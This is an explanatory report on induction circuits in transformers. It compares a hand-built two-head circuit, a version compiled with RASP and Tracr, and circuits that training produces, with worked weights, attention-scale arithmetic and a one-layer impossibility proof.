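# Induction circuits built by hand or by compiler, compared with those that training produces

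## What is an induction circuit, and which versions of it are being compared?

An induction circuit is a small group of connected components inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It lets the network continue a pattern already in its input. Language models read and predict text in units called tokens, which are often words or fragments of words. If token A came directly before token B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B as the next token. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Given only "N", GPT-2 relies on continuations that were common in its training text, such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

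A network performs induction when it predicts "athan" after "N" because "Nathan" occurred a few words earlier. If it predicts "athan" from "N" alone, it is using an association stored in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain the term "induction" by analogy with inductive reasoning, since B followed A before and so will probably follow A again.

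Induction is the standard example of a circuit found in a language model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it as a case study in three chapters of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces it as the prototypical circuit. Part of its appeal is that the rule holds for any A and B, so a network with the circuit can continue repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs would not help. A person can also follow the whole mechanism from input to output. The circuit also seems to matter for performance. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads, the components that do the final copying, formed in the same short window early in training in which the models became much better at using context. They had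 causal evidence for a link in small models, but mostly correlations in large ones.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Many models add a positional embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence (*Birth of a Transformer*, 2023). The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts this vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

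Transformer layers come in two types. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. Much of the work on induction uses attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers.

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score,

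s_ij = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ,

where W_QK is a matrix of weights. The current position i supplies the query in this product and the candidate position j supplies the key. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights that are positive and sum to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

The sum runs over position i and the positions before it, because a language model of this kind cannot use later tokens. The head then adds Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV to the residual stream at position i. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised this split of a head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. One can study either circuit while holding the other fixed.

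Softmax never puts all of the attention on one position. Suppose one of n positions matches the query and scores β, the attention scale, while the others score 0. The match receives e^β / (e^β + n − 1) of the attention. Among 100 positions, that is 60 per cent when β = 5 and more than 99 per cent when β = 10. Exact matching is the limit as β grows.

Heads in different layers can combine because a later head reads what an earlier head has added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition when the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys, and Q-composition when it enters the queries. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the earlier head's output enters the values, which are the vectors the later head copies, so information travels in two hops and the pair acts like one additional "virtual" head.

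All of this information shares one vector, the residual stream, which has a limited number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Networks can store more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This makes weights harder to interpret, because a single direction no longer represents a single feature.

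### The two-head account

In the usual account, a transformer uses two attention heads to predict B after the sequence A B C A (positions 1 to 4).

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the token before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 2 then holds its own token, B, and a record that A preceded it. Position 3 holds C and a record of B, and position 4 holds A and a record of C.

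The later head is the induction head. At position 4, its query comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at position 2, where the record is A. This use of one head's output in another head's keys is called K-composition. The match does not depend on which token B is. The induction head attends to position 2, and its OV circuit copies only the identity of B to position 4 and raises the logit for B. According to Elhage and colleagues, if the current token has not occurred before, induction heads attend to the first token of the sequence and contribute nothing.

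A single attention layer cannot do this in a standard transformer. A head computes its score from the contents of two positions, and before any other head has run, position 2 contains nothing about A. One-layer models do copy, but they use stored associations. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that attend from the fragment "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph", which works only because the weights already relate those tokens. The single layer lacks a key that depends on the preceding token, and adding a second layer is the ordinary way to get one. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of the current position's key and the previous position's. In-context learning, the improvement in prediction from having more context, then appeared in one-layer models that had not shown it before.

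Researchers often test whether a circuit depends on a component by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring what changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero in three language models. Accuracy on synthetic token sequences fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and fell severely in the one with 3 billion, while removing an equal number of randomly chosen heads made little difference. The random control is essential because removing any heads can damage a model generally. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating eight previous-token heads in the model Pythia 1B cut accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05 per cent to zero, and ablating matched random heads did no harm. In a second model, OLMoE, the same ablation cut accuracy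 from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent, but ablating random heads also cut it to 1.3 per cent, so much of that drop may reflect general damage.

Elhage and colleagues found the two-head mechanism in a trained model rather than designing it. They trained small attention-only transformers and read the mechanism off the weights of a two-layer model. They presented one previous-token head feeding one induction head as the minimal way to get the behaviour, and noted that other two-layer models develop heads that attend further back than one token. They later corrected a software bug in one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram showed that the original model was also more complicated than the two-head account, because two of its induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

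Idealised versions of the circuit came later. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses "idealized induction circuit" for a previous-token head and a later head that K-composes with it, and adds that in practice several heads of each type can cooperate. This report uses "textbook circuit" for the fully simplified version, abstracted from a learned circuit, in which one previous-token head feeds the keys of one induction head, with exact matching and exact copying. This version leaves out more of some components than of others. When Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced learned attention with idealised attention in his own two-layer models, the ideal previous-token head recovered 99 per cent of the performance at stake and a simple ideal induction head recovered about 65 per cent.

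### Hand-built, compiled and learned circuits

In a hand-built circuit, a person chooses the weights. The builder can prove what the circuit computes, and the proof shows that a transformer of a certain size can perform induction. For example, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs a three-layer transformer that performs induction without positional encoding, using an extra layer to compute each token's position. Such a proof does not show whether training would produce the same weights.

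In a compiled circuit, a program generates the weights from source code. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond roughly to those of a transformer. The algorithm is known because someone wrote it, and the location of every intermediate variable is known because Tracr gives each one its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, which rules out superposition. Lindner and colleagues wanted networks with known mechanisms for testing interpretability tools. They say that training could in principle produce the weights of their example models, but that these models are not necessarily realistic.

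A learned circuit is produced by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce prediction error. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight and measure the network's behaviour on any input, but the algorithm is a hypothesis that needs experimental support. In small models, that support can be good. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) followed a two-layer model through training and found no sign of previous-token heads or induction heads at step 120. By step 200, as the error dropped, the first layer had previous-token heads and the second had induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies an even smaller model, with two attention layers of one head each, and stresses that an induction head is an ordinary attention head that has learned a particular job.

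### Four levels of agreement

To say that a learned circuit matches a constructed one, it is necessary to say in what respect. Cognitive science has an older version of this problem. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recalls Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak equivalence, where two systems compute the same input-output function, and strong equivalence, where they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. Transformers allow a finer division:

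1. **Input-output behaviour.** The circuits make the same predictions from the same inputs.
2. **Attention patterns.** Corresponding heads attend to the same positions.
3. **The graph.** The same heads feed one another through the same connections.
4. **The weights.** The matrices contain the same numbers.

Two networks can both predict B after the sequence A B C A while using different mechanisms. One may be the textbook circuit, and the other may use what Olsson and colleagues call "pointer arithmetic", for which they saw evidence in GPT-2. In pointer arithmetic, the first head attends from position 4 to the earlier A at position 1 and copies its position. The second head shifts that position forward by one and uses the result as its query, so it attends to position 2 and copies B. The output and the second head's attention are the same as in the textbook circuit, but the textbook circuit's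 first head is a previous-token head, which would attend from position 4 to position 3. *induction heads illustrated* diagrams both mechanisms and notes that the pointer version, which relies on Q-composition, seems to form less easily.

Even if both networks also have the same attention patterns, with a previous-token head and a later head that attends from position 4 to position 2, the connection between the heads can still differ. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined a trained transformer whose two attention layers showed the patterns of an induction circuit. It found that the queries and keys of the second attention layer depended on the MLP layer in between, whereas in the textbook circuit the first head feeds the second directly.

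Even two circuits with the same graph may have no weights in common, because the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate it, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Comparing raw weights is therefore rarely informative, and it makes more sense to compare what the matrices do to tokens. Other differences in the weights do matter, so circuits with the same graph can still differ in attention and output. For example, a circuit with β = 5 and one with β = 10 will spread their attention very differently over 100 positions.

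Similar gaps appear outside induction. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. They then generated 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks scored at least 96 per cent, so accuracy could not be used to tell the six algorithms apart. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found such differences in networks that nobody had designed to differ. They trained 30 recurrent networks to perfect accuracy on one task and looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They also compared five models with GPT-2's architecture that differed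 only in their random seed. At a success threshold of 90 per cent, all five needed two attention heads for a grammatical task, but at 95 per cent some needed three, so the count depends partly on the chosen threshold.

A learned network may have no single correct circuit graph. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation that connects inputs to outputs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and enumerated its subnetworks. Many of these reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single subnetwork often had several consistent interpretations. The network had no attention heads, so the result applies to induction only by analogy. A hand-built or compiled circuit at least comes with a record of which graph its maker intended.

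## How is an induction circuit built by hand?

The simplest hand-built induction circuit has two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. To build it, a person assigns each piece of information a place in the residual stream, then chooses matrices that make each head read from one place and write to another. Nearly all the weights are zero.

### The weights

Take a vocabulary of V tokens and sequences of up to n positions, and divide the residual stream into four blocks:

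| Block | Width | Contents at position i | Component that writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | V | the token at position i | token embedding |
| Position | n | the number i | positional embedding |
| Previous token | V | the token at position i − 1 | head in layer 1 |
| Output | V | the predicted next token | head in layer 2 |

The circuit represents tokens and positions with one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Write e(a) for the vector of token a, and p_i for the vector of position i. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ, so it is an exact test of equality. If position i holds token t_i, the residual stream there starts as

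x_i = [e(t_i), p_i, 0, 0].

The head in layer 1 is the previous-token head, and its scores should depend only on position. Its QK matrix is therefore zero except in the part that compares the query's position block with the key's position block. That part is β₁S, where S is an n × n matrix with a 1 in row i and column i − 1 for every i from 2 to n. The product p_i S p_jᵀ equals 1 when j = i − 1 and 0 otherwise, so each position gives a score of β₁ to its predecessor and 0 to everything else. The OV matrix contains one identity block, which takes the token block of the attended position and writes it into the previous-token block. If attention is hard, meaning that all of it goes to the highest score, layer 1 leaves

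x_i = [e(t_i), p_i, e(t_{i−1}), 0].

The head in layer 2 is the induction head. Its QK matrix is zero except for βI, β times the identity matrix, in the part that compares the query's token block with the key's previous-token block. The score is then

s_ij = β e(t_i) · e(t_{j−1}),

which is β if the token before position j is the same as the current token, and 0 if it is not. The OV matrix again contains one identity block, this time from the token block to the output block. Finally, the unembedding matrix reads only the output block and multiplies it by a number γ to give the logits. It needs this factor because attention weights never exceed 1. With four tokens in the vocabulary and a perfect copy of b in the output block, γ = 1 gives b a probability of only 0.48, while γ = 10 gives it more than 0.999.

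Apart from its size, the circuit has three adjustable numbers, β₁, β and γ. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also finds that three numbers, one for each step, are enough for an induction circuit. It uses a disentangled transformer, which concatenates head outputs instead of adding them as a standard transformer does.

The previous-token block must be separate from the token block. If the first head added its copy to the token block, position 3 of the sequence d a b c a would hold both a and b, and the induction head would copy both. Trained models can keep the two separate in a similar way. Scherlis, whose replication Olsson and colleagues published, found that the previous-token head copied its information into a new subspace and that the induction head's QK matrix mapped it back to the ordinary token embedding.

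The OV matrices also leave out everything the prediction does not need. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes what happens when heads instead copy the full contents of a position. After two heads, the residual stream is a sum of eight embeddings, four for tokens and four for positions. At the last position of d a b c a, these would be token a and position 5, c and 4, b and 3, and a and 2, but the prediction uses only the embedding of b.

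Separate blocks are easy to read but use many dimensions. *Birth of a Transformer* gives explicit weights for the same two-head circuit without separate blocks. It assigns each token and position a random vector in d dimensions and builds each matrix as a sum of outer products, one for each association to be stored. With vectors written as columns, the first-layer matrix is Σ p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ, which reduces to S when the position vectors are one-hot. The first head multiplies a token's vector by a random matrix instead of moving it to another block, and the result is nearly orthogonal to all the other vectors. The paper's experiments use d = 128 for a vocabulary of 65 characters and sequences of 256 positions, where separate blocks would need 3 × 65 + 256 = 451 dimensions. In the smaller space, vectors that should be orthogonal overlap slightly, typically by about 1/√d.

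### Running it on d a b c a

After layer 1, each position of the sequence d a b c a holds its own token and a record of the token before it. The last a then compares itself with all five records:

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Attention, β = 2 | Attention, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d | 0 | 0.088 | 0.007 |
| 2 | a | d | 0 | 0.088 | 0.007 |
| 3 | b | a | β | 0.649 | 0.974 |
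| 4 | c | b | 0 | 0.088 | 0.007 |
| 5 | a | c | 0 | 0.088 | 0.007 |

Only position 3 matches. Its attention weight is e^β / (e^β + 4), and the head copies b from it. The remaining attention copies the wrong tokens. When β = 2, the output block holds 0.65 of b, 0.18 of a, and 0.09 each of c and d. Token a gets a double share because it occupies two of the four positions that do not match.

The table assumes that the previous-token head has hard attention. If that head is also soft, the errors add up because the records become mixtures. When β₁ = β = 2, the record at position 3 is only 79 per cent a, and the records at positions 2, 4 and 5 each wrongly contain some a. The weight on position 3 drops from 0.65 to 0.50. When both scales are 5, that weight drops only from 0.974 to 0.971.

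### Attention scale and context length

A score of β = 5 is plenty for five positions, but among 1,000 positions it gives the match only 0.13 of the attention. The other 999 positions have a score of 0, but each still counts as e⁰ = 1 in the sum. Solving w = e^β / (e^β + n − 1), the formula for the match's weight, for β gives

β = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)).

A weight of 99 per cent among 1,000 positions therefore requires a β of about 11.5, and the same weight among 100,000 positions requires about 16.1. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required β. This growth is slow, and a builder can compensate by multiplying the QK matrix by a larger number. But with any fixed β, the circuit stops working beyond some length.

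*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand constructions for transformers, gives a general bound. If the highest score exceeds every other score by at least γ (here a gap, not the unembedding factor), the attention weights differ from hard attention by at most 2ne^(−γ) in total. For 1,000 positions and a gap of 11.5, the bound is about 0.02, which is almost exactly the true difference. For a gap of 5, the bound is above 13, which is uninformative because two sets of attention weights can never differ by more than 2.

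A builder can also accept some error and remove it afterwards. For values of 0 or 1 and sequences of at most N positions, *The Transformer Cookbook* scales the scores until the gap is ln 8N, or about 9 for 1,000 positions. Each retrieved value is then within 1/4 of the correct value, and a feed-forward (MLP) layer can round it to 0 or 1.

The previous-token head suffers from the same dilution if it uses the matrix S, but a penalty on distance can limit it. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, use a position rule that subtracts p(z − 1) from the score of a token z places back and excludes the current position. Each further step back then multiplies the weight by e^(−p), so the previous token gets at least 1 − e^(−p) of the attention, however long the context is. For p = 5, that is more than 99 per cent. An induction head cannot use such a penalty because its match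 may be anywhere in the context.

Wang and colleagues prove that a two-layer, one-head transformer built this way approximates induction with an error of at most C/e^p at every sequence length, where C is a constant. This is consistent with the arithmetic above because their target function is itself a softmax average over earlier tokens, so the second head has to reproduce the spread of attention rather than eliminate it.

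### First positions, repeats and missing matches

In the worked example, position 1 holds d and has no predecessor. Under the usual rule that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, its softmax has only one term, so the previous-token head attends from position 1 to itself and records d as the predecessor of d. The example starts with d because this false record does no harm as long as d does not return.

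The first position has no predecessor, so it records its own token, which causes an error even in a simple induction example such as a b c a. The recorded predecessors are a, a, b and c, so the last a matches position 1 as well as position 2. When β = 5, the output block contains 0.500 of a and 0.497 of b, and the circuit narrowly predicts a instead of b. One remedy is to begin every sequence with a special start token that never occurs again. *The Transformer Cookbook* uses another, defining its predecessor operation to return a vector of zeros when no predecessor exists.

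A may also have occurred several times with different successors. In d a b a c a, the last a matches positions 3 and 5 equally, so b and c tie. If b had followed a three times and c once, the output block would contain about three quarters b and one quarter c, provided β is large. The unembedding then exaggerates the difference. When γ = 10, the two logits are 7.5 and 2.5, which makes b about 150 times as probable as c, so the circuit in effect predicts the most frequent successor. To predict b with probability 0.75, it would need the logarithms of the frequencies as logits, which a linear unembedding cannot compute.

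Authors define the correct answer differently when the current token has several earlier occurrences. Wang and colleagues define induction as averaging over all matches. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives separate constructions for the most recent successor and the most frequent one. In its example A C A B D A C D C A, the C in ninth place has two earlier occurrences, the first followed by A and the second by D. The most recent successor is D. Both successors are equally frequent, so the second construction breaks the tie alphabetically and gives A.

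A builder can make the circuit above prefer the latest match by adding a small term to the scores that rises with position, such as εj/n for position j in a context of n tokens. The term must be small enough that a late position without a match never beats an early one with a match. Favouring the latest match strongly in a softmax requires large scores. If two matches lie 100 places apart in a context of 1,000 tokens, their scores differ by ε/10, so giving the later one 99 per cent of the attention they share requires an ε of about 46. The match score β has to be larger still. The trained two-layer model in *'Recency bias' in an induction head* fits neither definition exactly, because its induction head had a slight bias towards later tokens.

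Lastly, A may not have occurred before. All the scores are then 0, so attention is uniform and the output block contains the frequencies of all tokens so far. In d a b a c, the final c is new, a has appeared twice, and the other tokens have appeared once. When γ = 10, the circuit predicts a with a probability of 0.71, only because a is common.

A start token can solve this problem too. The builder gives it a score of β/2 from every query and makes the OV matrix copy nothing from it. A match outscores the start token, but when there is no match, the start token takes most of the attention and the head adds almost nothing. This requires a larger scale. For the start token to take 99 per cent of the attention among 1,000 positions, β/2 has to be about 11.5, which makes β about 23. Learned induction heads often rest on the first token in the same way, as the candidate heads in *causal scrubbing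 results on induction heads* did. Elhage and colleagues note that the value vectors at such resting positions are small.

### The position-based alternative

A builder can also write down weights for pointer arithmetic, the version of induction that uses Q-composition. The blocks are the same, except that a pointer block of width n replaces the previous-token block.

1. The QK matrix of the first head compares token blocks, so from the last a in d a b c a it attends to the a at position 2.
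2. Its OV matrix copies the position block, so the pointer block at position 5 now contains p_2.
3. The QK matrix of the second head compares the query's pointer block with the key's position block, using the transpose of S. This adds one to the pointer, so position 3 gets a score of β.
4. The second head copies b from position 3 to the output block, as before.

In the K-composition circuit, position 3 stores the token before it whether or not a appears again, whereas in this circuit both heads operate at the last position.

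Pointer arithmetic needs positions in the residual stream, because an OV matrix can only copy what is there. Elhage and colleagues used models that add positional information only when computing queries and keys, so pointer arithmetic cannot work in them. They point out that rotary attention, a popular way of encoding position, also keeps positions out of the residual stream. K-composition only needs a first head whose scores favour the previous position, which either scheme can provide. Without any positional encoding, K-composition needs an extra layer, as in the three-layer construction in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*.

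Pointer arithmetic also has a problem in its matching step, because the current a matches itself as well as the earlier a. Unless the builder penalizes attention to the current position, the first head splits its attention equally between positions 5 and 2. The pointer then contains p_2 at only half strength, so position 3 scores β/2, and when β = 5 its attention weight is 0.75 instead of 0.97.

Repeated tokens make this worse. If a has occurred k times before, the first head in the pointer-arithmetic circuit spreads its attention over k positions, and each successor scores only β/k. In the K-composition circuit, every match scores the full β however many there are. Suppose a has occurred five times in a context of 1,000 tokens and β = 11.5. The five successors together receive 99.8 per cent of the attention with K-composition, but about 5 per cent with pointer arithmetic, unless its first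 head can choose one occurrence.

However, pointer arithmetic creates no false record at position 1. The K-composition circuit failed on `a b c a` without a start token, but with pointer arithmetic the last `a` points to position 1 and the second head copies `b` from position 2.

### Why two layers?

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer would have to be very large. In their version of the task, the transformer must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose that a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of numerical precision does this correctly for all sequences of length n over an alphabet of three symbols. Then

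hmp = Ω(n),

which means that the product of the three numbers must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. The theorem covers a wide class of models. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and so can the step that turns the result of attention into an output, so adding an MLP layer after the heads does not help.

The proof turns the transformer into a solution to a communication problem. Alice has k bits, f_1 to f_k. Bob has a number i* between 1 and k and wants to know the bit f_i*. Alice can send him one message, and since she does not know i*, the message must contain at least k bits. Now form the sequence

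e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

in which Bob chooses the e's: e_i* is a question mark and the others are 0. If Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob has the number 2, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The correct output at the end is the symbol that followed the earlier question mark, which is exactly the bit that Bob wants.

In a one-layer transformer, each key and each value depends on a single token and its position. Alice therefore knows the keys and values of her symbols, and she also knows the query because its token is always a question mark. For each head, she can add up her part of the softmax average and send Bob the result, rounded to a number of bits proportional to mp. Bob adds his part and computes the answer. The message's total length is proportional to hmp and must be at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits.

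A two-layer transformer can be far smaller. Sanford and colleagues note that a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and a precision of order log n are enough when the alphabet has no more than n symbols. The circuit with four blocks is larger because it uses n dimensions for positions. A compact version has to encode each position in a few precise numbers.

The bound applies only to transformers that are right on every sequence, so it does not rule out a single layer that is usually right. It also hardly restricts short contexts. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an hmp of about 147,000, so the theorem does not prevent it from performing induction over 1,000 tokens. Separate experiments show that small one-layer models fail in practice. In *Birth of a Transformer*, one-layer models predicted about 55 per cent of the repeated pairs correctly,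 while two-layer models reached 99 per cent when the tokens to watch for were fixed and 95 per cent when they varied.

The argument fails if a key can also include the preceding token. The key at the position of f_i then depends on e_i, which Bob chose, so Alice can no longer compute her part of the sum. A single layer is then enough, because the induction head above used the first layer only to obtain this key. The head can now use e(t_i) as its query, e(t_{j−1}) as its key and e(t_j) as its value. Olsson and colleagues made essentially this change to their one-layer models.

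### More heads and feed-forward layers

One head per layer is enough to match a single token. To match longer patterns, Wang and colleagues define a generalised induction head that compares the last n − 1 tokens with every earlier run of n − 1 tokens (n is the size of the pattern, not the length of the context) and gives partial credit for partial matches. Their construction still has two layers, but the first has H heads, which together supply the n − 1 preceding tokens as separate pieces of information. The error is at most (C/H)^q, where q can be any whole number and C is of order nq², so a number of heads proportional to n gives a good approximation.

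Isolating one token may take several heads. Under the distance penalty, every head attends most to the nearest token, so no single head can isolate the one two places back, but a weighted combination of heads with different penalties can. With one-hot positions, a single head can attend exactly two places back by using S² in place of S.

Matching longer patterns is harder with only one head in the first layer. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under a technical assumption, that a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer cannot perform induction on the last k tokens when k is 4 or more. A builder can add heads, as Wang and colleagues do, or layers.

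Feed-forward layers let a head match tokens or phrases by more kinds of similarity. A QK matrix alone compares two vectors with a bilinear formula. This can express any similarity between single one-hot tokens, because the matrix can hold a separate score for every pair. It is more limited when tokens are dense vectors, or when the similarity of two phrases is more than a sum of similarities between their words. Wang and colleagues show that feed-forward layers can approximate a general similarity function, provided it meets a regularity condition, and mention synonyms and antonyms as relations a head could then match. The approximation adds an error that falls as the feed-forward layers get wider but rises with sequence length, whereas the bounds for the simpler circuits don't depend on length.

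### What the construction idealises

The builder made several convenient choices along the way. Gradient descent need not make any of them, so these are the places to look for differences in learned circuits:

- *Orthogonal embeddings.* Different tokens have a dot product of exactly 0. For random vectors in 128 dimensions, the overlap is typically about 0.09 in either direction. At a scale of 11.5, an unrelated token would then score around 1 or −1 where the ideal circuit gives it 0.
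- *One block per variable.* The circuit needs 3V + n dimensions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024, which comes to about 152,000 dimensions, and the residual stream of its smallest version has 768. Its heads are narrower still, with 64 dimensions each.
- *Near-hard attention.* The clean description of each step assumes that β₁ and β are large for the length of the context. At smaller scales, every record and every copy is a mixture.
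- *No other task.* Nothing else writes to the output block. In *Birth of a Transformer*, a feed-forward layer also stores which characters commonly follow which, and it adds its predictions to the same logits. If the tokens that call for induction are always the same, the builder can delete them from the stored table. If they vary from one sequence to the next, there is no such simple division of labour.
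- *No normalisation.* Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, and the construction leaves this step out. *The Transformer Cookbook* shows how to limit its effect by storing every number alongside its negative, which keeps the mean at zero and leaves only a change of scale. This doubles the width, and any change of scale also changes the effective β.

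## What do RASP and Tracr produce from the same algorithm?

Someone who builds a circuit by hand has to decide what each head does and where in the residual stream each result goes. If the programmer instead writes the algorithm in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), the Tracr compiler turns the program into weights and decides where the results go. For induction, the compiled circuit is close to the hand-built one, but Tracr's fixed rules make it easier to tell which features of the weights come from the algorithm.

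### Induction in four lines

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) presents RASP, a language designed as a model of what transformers can compute. Every variable is a sequence with one value per position. The language supplies `tokens`, the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0.

Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For an input of three tokens, `indices + 1` is [1, 2, 3]. A program moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and for each query position it marks all the key positions that meet the condition. `aggregate` then averages a sequence's values over the marked positions. If only one position is marked, it returns that position's value unchanged. If none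 is marked, it returns a default value, which the programmer can set.

Induction takes four lines, where k stands for the key and q for the query:

```
before = select(indices, indices, k == q - 1)
prev   = aggregate(before, tokens)
match  = select(prev, tokens, k == q)
next   = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

For the input d a b c a, `prev` is [–, d, a, b, c], where the dash is the default value. For the last a, `match` marks only index 2, where `prev` is a, so `next` is b. Each aggregation needs one head, which must be in a later layer than anything it uses. Weiss and colleagues use this rule to calculate how many layers and heads are enough for a task. For induction, it gives two layers with one head each.

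RASP normally has no causal mask, so at every position except the last, the program can select later positions and copy their tokens instead of predicting them. Without a mask, its output for d a b c a is [a, b, c, a, b]. The first four values are correct only because each position copied the token to its right. With a mask, the output is [–, –, –, –, b], and the b is a real prediction.

In RASP, a programmer could add the causal mask by combining `match` with `select(indices, indices, k <= q)`. Tracr does not accept such combinations because Lindner and colleagues restrict each selector to one key variable and one query variable. Instead, they provide a setting that applies a causal mask to every selector.

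The Tracr paper includes programs that count, sort and check brackets, but none for induction, and the example in the introduction to DeepMind's Tracr repository reverses a sequence. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) does include induction heads, in its standard library for RASP-L, a variant of RASP for transformers that cannot look ahead. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which recovers programs from trained models, uses another RASP dialect, with ready-made versions of both conditions in the program above.

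### From program to weights

Suppose the vocabulary has 50 tokens and the context has 20 positions. Tracr needs both numbers in advance, so although the RASP program works at any length, the compiled circuit has a fixed maximum. Lindner and colleagues divide compilation into six steps. For the induction program, they work out as follows:

1. Tracr converts the program into a graph. The graph starts from `tokens` and `indices` and ends at `next`, and each operation is a node.
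2. It lists the values that each variable can take: 50 for `tokens`, 20 for `indices`, and 50 each for `prev` and `next`. Its rules for this are simple, and may include values that never occur, but they never miss one that does.
3. It translates each node separately. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head, with the condition in the QK matrix and the copying in the OV matrix. The QK matrices contain the same tables as in the hand-built circuit: S for `before`, here 20 × 20, and a 50 × 50 identity matrix for `match`.
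4. It assigns the heads to layers according to the longest path from the input, which puts `prev` in layer 1 and `next` in layer 2. Tracr always follows an attention layer with an MLP layer, so this model has two MLP layers that do nothing.
5. It gives each variable its own block of the residual stream, with one dimension for each possible value. The block stays reserved through the whole network.
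6. It splits each QK and OV matrix into the separate query, key, value and output matrices that a standard transformer uses, and sets the size of the network to fit.

The MLP layers are idle because the program has no elementwise operations. In RASP's original syntax, the first line would be `select(indices, indices - 1, ==)`, which makes `indices - 1` a separate variable. Tracr would compute it with an MLP layer that acts as a lookup table, with one entry for each of the 20 positions. The previous-token head would have to come after this MLP layer, so the model would need three attention layers, the first of them idle. The depth of the compiled network can therefore depend on how the same condition is written.

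Tracr also requires every input to begin with a start token, which a head attends to when nothing matches, as in the hand-built circuit. But the attention scale is much larger. Lindner and colleagues give a match a score of 100, the start token 50 and everything else 0. With one match, all the other positions together receive about 2 × 10⁻²² of the attention. With no match, the start token receives at least 99 per cent of it in any context shorter than about 10¹⁹ positions.

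### How wide is the compiled circuit?

The four variables use 50 + 20 + 50 + 50 = 170 dimensions, the same as the 3V + n of the hand-built circuit. Tracr adds one dimension for the start token and another that always contains 1, for a total of 172. Together, the QK and OV matrices of the two heads have about 118,000 entries, of which only about 170 are nonzero.

A trained model can work with fewer dimensions. The models in *Birth of a Transformer* had 128, with a larger vocabulary and a longer context. The gap also appears in sequence reversal. Weiss and colleagues trained 256-dimensional transformers to reverse sequences of up to 100 tokens from an alphabet of 100. A Tracr version would need at least 500 dimensions, because the token, position, length, opposite position and output each have about 100 possible values.

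Some of this width can be avoided even without training. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that sets a transformer's weights from code in the style of the Python library NumPy. The paper's construction stores the position as a number in one dimension. Tracr can store numbers this way too, but its heads accept only one-hot variables as keys and queries, so it still needs the 20 position dimensions.

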